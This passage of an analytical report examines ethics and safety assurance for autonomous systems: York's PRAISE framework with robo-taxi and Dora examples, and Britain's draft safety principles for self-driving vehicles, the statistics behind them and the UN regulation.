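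The name "4+1" is a deliberate reference to York's principles of software safety, where the "+1" means matching confidence to risk. Porter and colleagues have not yet settled whether a riskier or less equitable system should also have to be more transparent.

### The robo-taxi argument

Their worked example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

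The developers begin by listing everyone the service affects, including passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers who build and run the cars, the manufacturer, the operator and the council. Human taxi drivers are in the example's list of people at risk but not in its list of beneficiaries, which already suggests a problem.

For each group, the developers then argue that there is a real benefit. They have to show what kind of benefit it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group, and then keep monitoring it. Passengers might get more convenient travel, and pedestrians might get cleaner air. The developers should consult the people affected, since it is partly up to them how much these benefits matter. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". According to a later paper on PRAISE,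 emerging regulation generally does not require developers to demonstrate any benefit.

The argument about harm has the same form, with severity in place of significance. The harms include injuries, stress, invasion of privacy by the cars' cameras, lost livelihoods, exploitation in the supply chain and environmental damage. A pedestrian detector might also work badly for people who were rare in its training data. Some risk can remain if it is small, or if the people who bear it get enough in return. Engineers have long set tolerable levels for physical injury, but Porter and colleagues say the threshold for psychological harm or loss of privacy is still an open question.

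The autonomy argument covers only people close to the system. The taxi should not manipulate or deceive them, and it should respond to features of the world that they would want it to consider. For instance, a woman travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party. People should be able to give informed consent or opt out, although a trusted regulator may consent for them where asking everyone is impractical. They should also be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi. The wheelchair user could neither stop nor avoid the grocery robot that blocked the way off the road.

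Finally, the developers argue that the distribution is fair, which takes three steps:

1. They remove unacceptable combinations of roles. Nobody should bear only risk, nobody who gets a minimal benefit should go uncompensated, and nobody who bears risk should have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the developers cannot achieve this, they should not deploy the service.
2. They check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. It might do so if wheelchair users could not get into the cars, or if people on low incomes had to go further to find affordable transport.
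3. A mixed team of specialists and affected people, or their representatives, looks for a distribution that everyone can endorse. They use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people move back and forth between their judgements about the case, general principles and practical facts, adjusting each until nobody wants further changes.

In the robo-taxi example, agreement might depend on retraining the human drivers, guaranteeing passengers' privacy and publishing air-quality measurements. The council might also agree to reconsider the service if air quality fell below a set level.

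### A service that passes on the total and fails on the distribution

All the figures in the table below are invented for illustration. They put a money value on one year of benefits and harms from a robo-taxi service, including the risk of injury.

| Group | People | Benefit each | Harm or risk each | Net result each | Net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 40,000 | £150 | £10 | +£140 | +£5.6 million |
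| Pedestrians | 100,000 | £5 | £8 | −£3 | −£0.3 million |
| Displaced taxi drivers | 400 | £0 | £8,000 | −£8,000 | −£3.2 million |
| All groups | 140,400 | | | | +£2.1 million |

The service fails the first step of PRAISE's justice argument, although a council that looked only at the total would approve it. The drivers bear only harm, and the pedestrians get a very small benefit with no compensation for their risk. A levy of £80 a year on each passenger would raise £3.2 million, enough to replace all the drivers' lost earnings and still leave each passenger £60 better off. The drivers would be compensated only if the levy were actually collected and paid to them.

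The table makes the problem look easier than it is, because it treats a lost livelihood and a risk of injury as measurable on the same scale. PRAISE leaves such comparisons to discussion instead of arithmetic, which reflects the difficulty better but gives less definite answers.

The result also depends on how the maker groups the people affected. The grocery fleet exposed one district to 45 times the risk of another, but a citywide average would hide this difference if the maker entered "pedestrians" as a single group. The instruction to look for existing inequalities might prompt a careful team to separate the districts, but the template doesn't specify which divisions matter. PRAISE does better with the housebound customers who never got their food, because the maker would have to show that they benefited, not just that the robot arrived.

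### A trial on a real system

The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* lists only one trial, of Ufonia's voice agent Dora. Dora telephones patients, for example after cataract surgery, holds a clinical conversation and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned it. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) worked through the argument in four workshops.

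They already had some encouraging evidence about Dora's performance. In one study, Dora's recommendations had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% when compared with those of an ophthalmologist who had not seen them. It missed about 6% of the patients the ophthalmologist would have flagged, and flagged about 14% of the others. In a separate review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment.

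The workshops' most useful findings were about clinicians, whose risks had received less attention than those of patients, hospitals or Ufonia. Trainees learn partly by making routine follow-up calls, so automating the calls could deprive them of practice. Experienced staff might burn out faster if Dora took all the easy cases. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, and individual clinicians generally cannot refuse. Clinicians also cannot easily intervene while Dora is calling perhaps 80 patients at once, though this ability to make many calls at once is much of the reason for using it.

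Clinicians could therefore get the blame for a harmful outcome that they had little power to prevent. Kaas and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. They suggest that hospitals clarify who is responsible for what and give clinicians more support and training.

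Some patients could also lose out, including people who don't speak English or are uncomfortable on the telephone. The suggested remedies were to let patients choose a human caller and to give them a number to ring with concerns. But in one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four weeks after Dora was introduced, so even patients who could not use it may have benefited from the extra clinical time.

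The trial suggests that PRAISE can reveal neglected concerns and lead to practical changes, but it is weaker evidence that the template can justify approving a system. The participants were the paper's authors, from York and Ufonia, and three of them had helped to design PRAISE. No patient representatives took part, which is a serious gap because the top claim is about what affected people could reasonably reject. The participants also did not compare PRAISE with another method, so a good conventional review might have found the same problems.

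The team described its conclusions as interim. It found no clear case of an unacceptable combination of roles, but this finding assumed that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", a question the team had left open. The York page presents the trial as an evaluation of PRAISE without mentioning that the results were interim.

### Accountability

The clinicians' position shows that applying the four principles can reveal some accountability problems. But Porter and colleagues deliberately leave out a principle of responsibility, because responsibility is complicated and involves different methods, particularly legal ones. They expect somebody will eventually write a separate argument about responsibility and connect it to PRAISE.

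Such an argument would have a lot to cover. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe three gaps that arise in developing autonomous systems:

- The **semantic gap** arises when developers cannot completely specify what the system should do.
- The **responsibility gap** arises when the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible for harm are missing.
- The **liability gap** arises when the normal conditions for getting compensation to victims are missing.

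One accident can involve all three. Suppose a robo-taxi stops across a cycle lane to let a passenger out, because nobody specified how to weigh the passenger's convenience against a cyclist's safety. A cyclist swerves and breaks a wrist. The designers did not foresee the situation, the passenger had no control over where the taxi stopped, and the remote operator was dealing with another car. The cyclist may be unable to show that any particular person was at fault, and may struggle to get compensation.

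The service could still do well on the four principles. Cyclists might face only a small risk, get cleaner air in return and be no worse off than anyone else. A defender of PRAISE might reply that cyclists could reasonably reject any service that left injured people without compensation, so the top claim already excludes this one. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it means that the definition excludes the service and the four principles do not. A team that followed the principles carefully might never discuss compensation.

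The gaps also need different remedies. Compulsory insurance could compensate the cyclist without establishing who was to blame. A finding that a manager had been negligent would be of little use to the cyclist if neither the manager nor the company could pay. Completing the specification after the accident would prevent another like it, but would not settle who should be held accountable.

The simplest principle, "name a responsible person", could make matters worse. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility, points out that safety-critical AI often involves a long chain of developers, suppliers and regulators, and that operators can end up taking the blame for outputs they did not create. A hospital could satisfy the principle by naming the clinician on duty, which would officially make the clinician the moral crumple zone. A better version would require the responsible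 person or organisation to have enough information and power to prevent the harm, and would separately require a source of compensation.

### Sustainability

PRAISE covers environmental damage under non-maleficence. In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) explore how this works using a hypothetical city that wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with electric autonomous vehicles. They compare three fleets that would each provide about 250,000 passenger-kilometres a day, and they tried to use realistic data.

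The table shows some of their results. The last four rows are judgements relative to the existing buses. A blue badge is a British parking permit for people with disabilities.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 two-seat and 250 four-seat light cars | 125 of each type of car, and 25 buses | 175 eight-seat shuttles |
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per day, over the vehicles' life cycle | 11.25 tonnes | 21.75 tonnes | 11.5 tonnes |
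| Transport for blue badge holders | Much worse | Much worse | No change |
| Autonomy of lone travellers | Much better | Better | Worse |
| Autonomy of large families | Much worse | Worse | Better |
| Jobs for bus drivers | Much worse | Worse | Much worse |

No fleet is best on every measure. The shuttles do well overall, but a lone traveller might have to share one with strangers late at night, and the bus drivers would lose their jobs. McDermid and colleagues suggest adding some small cars to the shuttle fleet, retraining the drivers and letting blue badge holders keep driving into the centre. The comparison is useful because the city hasn't bought anything yet, so changing the fleet is still cheap.

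One of the paper's carbon figures is slightly wrong. A two-seat car that emits 60 grams per kilometre and carries 1.5 people on average emits 40 grams per passenger-kilometre, not 45. Correcting this makes Fleet A slightly cleaner and leaves the order unchanged.

Fleet B averages 87 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, so a national limit of 50 grams would rule it out, but a limit of 100 would not. Such a limit has to come from outside the project. The fleet's eleven tonnes a day do no measurable harm to any identifiable person, so its developers could reasonably conclude that it harms nobody unjustifiably. Developers in a thousand other cities could conclude the same, even if their combined emissions were far too high. A principle about harm to affected people works fairly well for a polluted street, but for the climate it needs a limit that assigns each system a share of total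 emissions.

The people harmed may also be far from the city or not yet born. McDermid and colleagues discuss the mining of materials for batteries, and cite an estimate that producing a tonne of lithium emits 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But their fleet comparison includes only transport users, bus drivers and maintenance staff, and leaves out miners and future generations. Porter and colleagues ask how far along the supply chain and into the future an ethics argument should go, and warn that limiting its scope to keep it manageable could become "wilful myopia".

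McDermid and colleagues recommend checking for missing concerns against the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the "doughnut" model of economics, which combines a minimum standard of living with limits on environmental damage. They consider neither framework exhaustive and find that neither clearly covers human autonomy.

The Dora trial is a good reason to make sustainability a separate principle, even if it logically belongs under non-maleficence. Kaas and colleagues openly left out environmental damage "for reasons of scope" and noted it for future work. Readers who looked only at the structure of the argument would not notice the omission, because the non-maleficence module was still full of other harms, but they would notice an empty module labelled "sustainability".

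### Do engineers have the authority to judge fairness?

An engineer can measure a taxi's stopping distance, but has no special authority to decide that 400 drivers should lose their jobs. McDermid and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and agree that it is too much to expect a technically trained engineer to be competent in and responsible for all these extra concerns.

They propose dividing the work. Engineers supply information about the options, managers choose between them, and governments set the laws and limits within which managers choose. Specialists and affected people join the deliberation about fairness, and a few engineers would need enough training in ethics or environmental science to coordinate it. Governments should also produce ethics assurance cases for their own regulations. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and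 an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful parties from dominating the discussion.

This deals well with the worry about competence, since nobody expects the engineers to settle questions of fairness alone. Engineers also cannot avoid these questions by ignoring them, because whoever chooses the grocery robots' streets is already distributing risk. An explicit argument at least lets residents see and challenge that choice.

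The reply is less convincing about authority. Organising a workshop does not give an operator the right to decide what the drivers should accept, and the drivers may reject the representatives the operator picks for them. PRAISE makes the trade-offs visible, but its process of reflective equilibrium ends when nobody wants further changes, and it has no rule for what to do if that never happens. An elected council could break a deadlock because it has a mandate that the workshop lacks, though McDermid and colleagues worry that the public might dismiss expert judgement as "elitism".

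### Joining ethics to system safety and machine learning

In March 2025, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combined PRAISE with two other York methods. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded: it considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, connects the ethical and technical arguments, and builds on established safety practice. The two other methods are:

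- **SACE** (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which covers the whole system. Developers define where the robot will operate, look for hazardous scenarios, set safety requirements, and plan for failures and for situations outside the intended conditions.
- **AMLAS** (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which covers a learned component, such as a pedestrian detector. Developers turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, then justify its data, training, testing and installation.

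Porter and colleagues had already indicated how the parts might fit together. They place safety engineering under non-maleficence and mention AMLAS as guidance for examining training data. For the grocery robot, the ethics argument would include a claim that the robot does not harm pedestrians unjustifiably. SACE would turn that claim into requirements for when the robot must stop, and AMLAS would turn those into requirements for what its detector must recognise.

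Connecting the machine-learning and ethics arguments can fill gaps that each leaves on its own. Suppose that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians overall but 10% of wheelchair users (both figures are invented). Under a machine-learning argument based only on the average, the detector would pass. A separate ethics argument might include equal protection as a requirement without anyone checking whether the detector meets it. If developers connect the two, they have to test the detector separately on wheelchair users, and the results become evidence for or against the claim that the system is fair.

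The combination does not necessarily cover everything. University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* uses the word "comprehensive", but McDermid describes BIG there as a step in the "integration and consolidation" of existing methods. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents BIG as addressing a critical gap in the deployment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. That would extend the approach to new systems without necessarily adding a missing principle. If the ethics argument has no module on responsibility, connecting it to two technical arguments will not create one, and testing will not reveal a group of people whom nobody listed.

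The connections between the arguments also need checking. For example, the ethics argument might include evening deliveries among the robot's benefits, while the argument for its detector assumes daylight. Each argument could be sound for its own conditions, but the robot would still be unsafe on a dark pavement.

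## What does a government include and leave out when it puts safety principles into law?

On 17 June 2026 the British government published a draft list of ten safety principles for self-driving vehicles and asked the public what was missing. The transport secretary will use the final list when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains how officials chose the ten principles and why they rejected several others.

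### What the Act requires

The list gets its legal role from the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which sets a "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The result depends on the place and circumstances, so a driverless taxi might pass for a city centre in dry weather but fail for a mountain road in snow.

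To help decide what is acceptably safe, the Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims:

1. Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
2. Roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety on the statement of safety principles. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect. Revising it is easier because, after another consultation, a new version takes effect in 40 days unless either House objects. A later minister could therefore remove a principle without Parliament voting for the change.

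In assessing safety, the minister "must have particular regard" to the statement. This wording leaves room for judgement, so a vehicle that fell short on one principle would not automatically fail. A vehicle that met all ten would still have no legal right to authorisation, because under the Act the minister "may", but need not, authorise a vehicle that passes the self-driving test and meets the other requirements.

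The statement is also used after vehicles are approved. The minister has to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform, including how consistent this is with the principles. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the regulator that supervises vehicles in use will also consider the statement.

### Careful and competent drivers

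The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the government has chosen "equivalent" as the minimum. This minimum is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

The phrase is familiar but hard to define. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, reported on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much, so the Commissions left the choice to the minister. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed.

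Officials can make the words "careful" and "competent" more concrete, and so easier for assessors to apply, by borrowing from driving tests. Two British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework and applied it to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

The department gives three reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody has defined one, international rules use the same benchmark, and extra demands could delay vehicles that would save lives. The third reason depends on evidence that the vehicles are safer. The department relies mainly on peer-reviewed research by Waymo, an American robo-taxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. The department acknowledges that these results come from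 one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain. The results are good evidence that a self-driving fleet can be safe, but nobody had assessed the vehicles against the ten British principles, so they don't show whether those principles would separate safe fleets from dangerous ones.

### Who answered the call for evidence

Before writing the draft, the department ran a call for evidence from 10 June to 1 September 2025. It asked 39 questions and received 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations. A companion document with the same main title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the responses and breaks down the organisations by type:

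| Type of organisation | Responses |
|---|---|
| Safety and road user groups | 11 |
| Research, consultancy and professional organisations | 10 |
| Insurers | 9 |
| Vehicle technology developers and manufacturers | 7 |
| Trade bodies | 7 |
| Legal organisations | 5 |
| Local government | 4 |
| Vehicle operators | 4 |
| Emergency services and police | 2 |
| Public sector | 2 |
| Highway authorities | 1 |
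| Other | 3 |
| Academia, disability groups, local representative groups, vehicle supply chain | 0 each |

The absence of disability groups is a serious weakness, because so many of the known problems with delivery robots involve wheelchairs, white canes and guide dogs. Several other respondents doubted that a self-driving vehicle would identify wheelchair users or people with mobility aids or guide dogs, and some pointed out that developers do not test their systems on dummies that vary in appearance and movement. But a trade body or an insurer is unlikely to know as much about crossing a road in a wheelchair as someone who does it every day.

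The next table shows the answers most relevant to completeness. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

| Proposal | Answers | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a principle on equality and fairness | 59 | 85% | 10% |
| Apply that principle to all road users | 55 | 80% | 2% |
| Treat three possible principles as the government proposed, leaving them off the list | 61 | 61% | 26% |
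| Add other principles | 55 | 45% | 22% |

These percentages come from small, self-selected groups. The 45% who wanted more principles were about 25 respondents, and they agreed little about what to add. Several who opposed additions said they could not comment on what was missing until they had seen a draft. The government had already planned the fairness principle that some respondents supported. PACTS (2024), a road safety charity, noted that the policy papers published with the original Bill promised one.

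The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the phrase "careful and competent", and supported it more once they understood that it meant a higher standard than average driving. They often found the phrase ambiguous, and tended to describe good driving by what drivers do, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than by crash statistics.

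### From five themes to ten principles

The department grouped the behaviours that respondents and workshop participants described into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It then wrote at least one principle for each theme and added others. The table gives shortened versions of the ten principles. The department does not state where every principle came from, so some origins are inferred from the wording.

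| | Draft principle | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users | Traffic rules |
| 2 | Stay in control at all times | Vehicle control |
| 3 | Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Hazards |
| 4 | Adapt to road and weather conditions | Road conditions |
| 5 | Behave predictably | Interaction |
| 6 | Improve road safety for everybody | The Act's second aim, and the fairness proposal |
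| 7 | Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | Interaction, and the fairness proposal |
| 8 | Interact safely with emergency services | Interaction |
| 9 | Drive autonomously only within design limits | Added for automated vehicles |
| 10 | Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate | Added for automated vehicles |

A list that starts from good human driving is likely to cover ordinary traffic well, because people have more than a century of experience of what goes wrong there, but it is less likely to cover failures that only machines have. Respondents suggested some behaviours specific to automated vehicles, including detecting faults in the vehicle, learning across a whole fleet, and making decisions transparently. None of these became a principle of its own, and Principles 9 and 10 are about limits and local conditions instead.

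Principle 6 differs from the others because improving road safety for everybody in Great Britain depends on thousands of vehicles over several years. An examiner cannot check this by watching one taxi, as they could check whether it slows down for rain. The explanatory text is more specific, and includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This goes further than most engineering lists towards a fair distribution of risk, but it still allows very uneven gains. For example, if self-driving taxis reduced injuries per million journeys from ten to two for passengers but only from ten to 9.9 for wheelchair users, neither group's risk would have increased. The text also does not define "group", so it is unclear whether the residents of one badly affected district would count.

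### From good driving to safer roads

The department comes close to claiming that its standard is sufficient, relying on two steps that could each fail. It considers that if each self-driving vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, these vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and that road safety will improve overall.

The problem with the first step is that a driving test samples only a little behaviour. This works tolerably well for people, because somebody who can handle a busy roundabout can almost certainly recognise a horse, but a machine that handles the roundabout perfectly might not. Some respondents to the call for evidence warned that automated vehicles might vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain scenarios. A human driver's mistake usually affects one car, but every taxi running the same software could make the same mistake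 on the same day.

The second step assumes that safer vehicles make roads safer, but road safety also depends on how many miles those vehicles drive. To use invented figures, suppose a fleet has 20% fewer crashes per mile than the cars it replaces, but cheap rides and empty taxis travelling to customers increase the miles driven by 30%. Crashes would then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), even though every vehicle is safer. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highway and transport engineers, made this objection when it responded to the draft in August. It wants an additional principle that would let decision-makers consider and manage the traffic that self-driving vehicles generate.

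The annual report might show an overall decline in safety, but only after the minister has approved the vehicles and people have come to depend on them.

### What the department left out

The department considered three further principles and decided that the statement did not need them.

The department treats driving without human monitoring as implicit, which is reasonable. A vehicle that needs somebody to watch it does not travel autonomously under the Act, so it would fail the self-driving test whatever the list contained.

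**Cyber resilience** is the ability to withstand and recover from attacks on a vehicle's computers. The department plans to deal with it elsewhere, partly through type approval, the check that a vehicle design meets technical standards before anyone can sell it. Respondents who disagreed argued that type approval happens at a fixed point while attackers keep finding new methods, and that the existing UN regulation on vehicle cyber security was written for cars with human drivers.

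Strictly, the ten principles already exclude a vehicle that attackers can hijack, because it does not "maintain control" in every situation. But an assessor who tests Principle 2 by watching the vehicle brake on ice will not discover that an attacker can disable the brakes over the internet. Naming cyber resilience separately would lead assessors to look for a different kind of evidence, although it would not make the set formally more sufficient.

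**Explainability** is the ability to give an understandable account of why the vehicle did something. Its supporters argued that people need such accounts to trust the vehicles, and that checking whether the vehicles treat people fairly would be harder without them. The department again prefers to deal with it elsewhere, but the consultation paper does not specify where, although it does for cyber security.

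It also rejected principles on passengers' safety and wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigations, and sharing lessons from incidents, because each belonged in another part of the regulatory system. For example, the government could make software updates a condition of authorisation.

The passenger exclusion deserves more attention than it got. The call for evidence produced a report that two men in the United States stopped a driverless car and harassed the woman inside for several minutes. Earlier government research had identified 66 roles that drivers perform, 21 of which are hard to fulfil without a driver or attendant on board. CIHT adds that passengers may feel vulnerable if they cannot confirm the destination, change the route or get out quickly. All these problems could arise even if a taxi drove faultlessly. Principle 6 includes minimising risk to occupants, but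 the department wrote it as a road safety principle, so an assessor could easily read it as covering only crashes.

### The list or the whole legal framework?

Transparency, fail-safe design and verifiability do not appear by name in the draft. They do better once the rest of the law is included.

| | In the ten principles | Elsewhere in the Act or the UN regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Only clear signals to other road users | Powers to demand information and interviews, and a data recorder in every vehicle |
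| Fail-safe design | Partly, through staying in control and responding when the vehicle is near its limits | Rules for handing control back to a person |
| Verifiability | No | A safety case, checks on test methods, and monitoring in service |

The rules on handover show why it would be unfair to judge the list alone. Some vehicles will drive themselves for part of a journey and then demand that a person take over. The statement does not cover this, but the Act does, with rules more precise than anything in the ten principles. The person must be able to perceive the demand, including if they have a disability, and must get enough time to respond. Meanwhile, the vehicle must keep driving safely, give another alert when the time runs out, and deal with the situation if nobody takes control.

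The Act also assigns responsibility, which many lists of principles omit. Every authorised vehicle must have a named organisation with general responsibility for making sure it continues to pass the self-driving test. The organisation must be reputable, competent and financially sound, and is listed on a public register. The government can license operators for journeys with nobody in charge on board, and these operators must detect and respond to problems. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the organisation's agreement, and a single traffic offence by the vehicle is sufficient grounds.

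Britain's framework covers transparency less well. The minister can demand information to find out "whether, how or why" a vehicle broke traffic law, and withholding it is an offence, but a company can't hand over information it doesn't have. RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a British accident-prevention charity's response to the call for evidence, warns that when a single machine-learning system does everything from perception to steering, nobody may be able to explain its actions. The framework will probably secure a log of what the vehicle did, but may not secure the reasons for its actions, which level 4 of IEEE's scale for accident investigators requires.

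Anyone deciding whether to approve a vehicle should judge the whole framework, because approval depends on all of it. A city that read only the ten principles would count omissions that other parts of the law cover. But much of the framework does not exist yet. The department's call for evidence on the wider system, which covered operator licensing, data collection, cyber security and incident investigation, closed only on 5 March 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027. Until then, some of the exclusions are covered only by rules that the government has promised but not yet made. Before voting on the statement, Parliament could reasonably ask the minister to name the rule that will cover each exclusion and the body that will enforce it.

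Some concerns, such as the loss of taxi drivers' jobs, are outside both the list and its statutory purpose, because the Act restricts the principles to whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. Local government may take up some of these concerns. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists congestion, accessibility and passengers' safety among its criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, and discusses job losses and a fair transition for the taxi trade.

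### Why there is no numerical target

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against it for three main reasons. British fleets will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is hard to set because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Finally, the results arrive only after the vehicles have been driving, which is too late to decide whether to allow them on the road.

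A short calculation shows how strong the first reason is for deaths. If fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is

P(no fatal crashes) = e^(−rn).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%. Then rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n.

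RoSPA cites official statistics that record 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023. Total traffic is roughly 330 billion vehicle miles a year, which gives a rate of about five deaths per billion miles. For the upper bound to be no higher than this, a fleet would need

n = 3 ÷ (5 per billion) = 600 million miles

without a single fatal crash. A hundred taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years. The true requirement is slightly higher, because some crashes kill more than one person and so fatal crashes are rarer than deaths.

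Even 600 million miles would only be enough for a comparison with average drivers. Nobody publishes separate death rates for careful and competent drivers, but if theirs is half the average, the fleet would need 1.2 billion miles for a comparison with them. A good fleet could also fail by bad luck, since one with half the average rate would have 1.5 fatal crashes on average in 600 million miles and only a 22% chance of having none. After one fatal crash, the comparison with average drivers would require about 950 million miles.

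Waymo's 56.7 million miles are few compared with these figures. Even with no fatal crashes, they would put the upper bound at about 53 per billion miles, more than ten times the British average. Under Principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should come from similar places and circumstances, which makes foreign mileage even less useful. Miles driven before a major software update may also be weaker evidence, since the updated system is in some respects a different driver.

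Injuries are much more common, so the argument is weaker for them. RoSPA's figure of about 135,000 reported casualties a year works out at one for every 2.4 million miles. A fleet with no casualties would need only about 7.3 million miles to show that it was doing better than average, which the hundred taxis would cover in about 18 months. (RoSPA also quotes an estimate of one serious or fatal collision every one to two million miles. This looks far too high, since it would make serious collisions more frequent than reported casualties of every kind.)

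The government therefore has a good case against making a target for deaths a condition of authorisation, but a weaker case for having no numbers at all. It could set a provisional target for injuries or traffic offences once vehicles were in service, and tighten it as they drove more miles. It has already accepted the uncertainties of road statistics in its road safety strategy, which aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. The department is still working out which measures the annual report will use.

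### What the critics want

CIHT agreed with including all ten principles but thought the standard behind them was too low. It wants self-driving vehicles to cut deaths and serious injuries significantly, not just match good drivers. RoSPA had argued in 2025, before the draft existed, that the careful human driver should be "a floor, not a ceiling". Manufacturers can still exceed an "equivalent" standard, but under it the minister has little reason to refuse a vehicle that could easily have been safer.

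CIHT also considers Principle 7 too weak. It calls for vehicles to interact safely with vulnerable road users and be considerate around them, while CIHT wants vehicles to prioritise them, in line with the Highway Code. The difference matters when someone has to give way. A taxi that waits for a gap in a stream of pedestrians and then edges through it is arguably being considerate, but it is not giving them priority. MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier response from the motorcycle industry's trade body, raises a more basic worry, reporting that the technology still struggles to detect mopeds and motorcycles consistently. That is mainly a problem of possession, because the principles already require vehicles to detect hazards.

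In some of its most useful comments, CIHT asks how vehicles will behave where old and new road markings are both visible, where the road becomes too narrow for two vehicles to pass, and on wet nights when the markings are hard to see. The existing principles already cover these cases, which developers should turn into requirements and tests.

ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) comes from the trade association for transport technology. It supports the draft as a sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective measurements and practical requirements for evidence. Principle 4, on adapting to the weather, shows why. Suppose that heavy rain reduces the distance at which a taxi can reliably detect a pedestrian to 40 metres. It reacts in half a second and can slow by 4 metres per second squared on a wet road (the figures are invented). Using the same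 stopping-distance formula as for the grocery robot, its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 40,

which gives a maximum of 16 metres per second, or about 36 mph. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the taxi therefore has to slow down. An assessor can check this number, but could argue indefinitely about whether a vehicle "adapts". Clearer evidence would help to establish possession. Clearer definitions would improve determinacy, because two assessors who interpret a principle differently could reach opposite decisions about the same vehicle.

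RoSPA proposed five additional principles in 2025: equality and fairness, safety throughout the vehicle's life as its parts wear out, transparency, continuous learning, and ethical decision-making informed by the public. The draft includes much of the equality and fairness principle, but none of the other four as separate principles. RoSPA had accepted the government's three exclusions only on the condition that strong rules elsewhere covered them.

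It also described a case in which an ambulance driver wants a self-driving vehicle to pull onto a pavement where there are pedestrians. Principle 8 favours moving, but Principle 7 favours staying put. The draft does not rank the two principles, so developers will have to decide, and companies may decide differently.

### The United Nations regulation

British type approval will also involve an international regulation on automated driving systems. A UN forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, a week after Britain published its draft principles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada, which are not members, supported adding the rules to a 1998 agreement that does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

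The 1958 version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) forecast that this would take about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will then take effect, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

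The regulation relies mainly on a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which described the rules shortly before the vote, manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than simply pass fixed tests. An authority reviews the case. Manufacturers also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, credible test methods, continuous monitoring in service, and a recorder for safety-relevant data.

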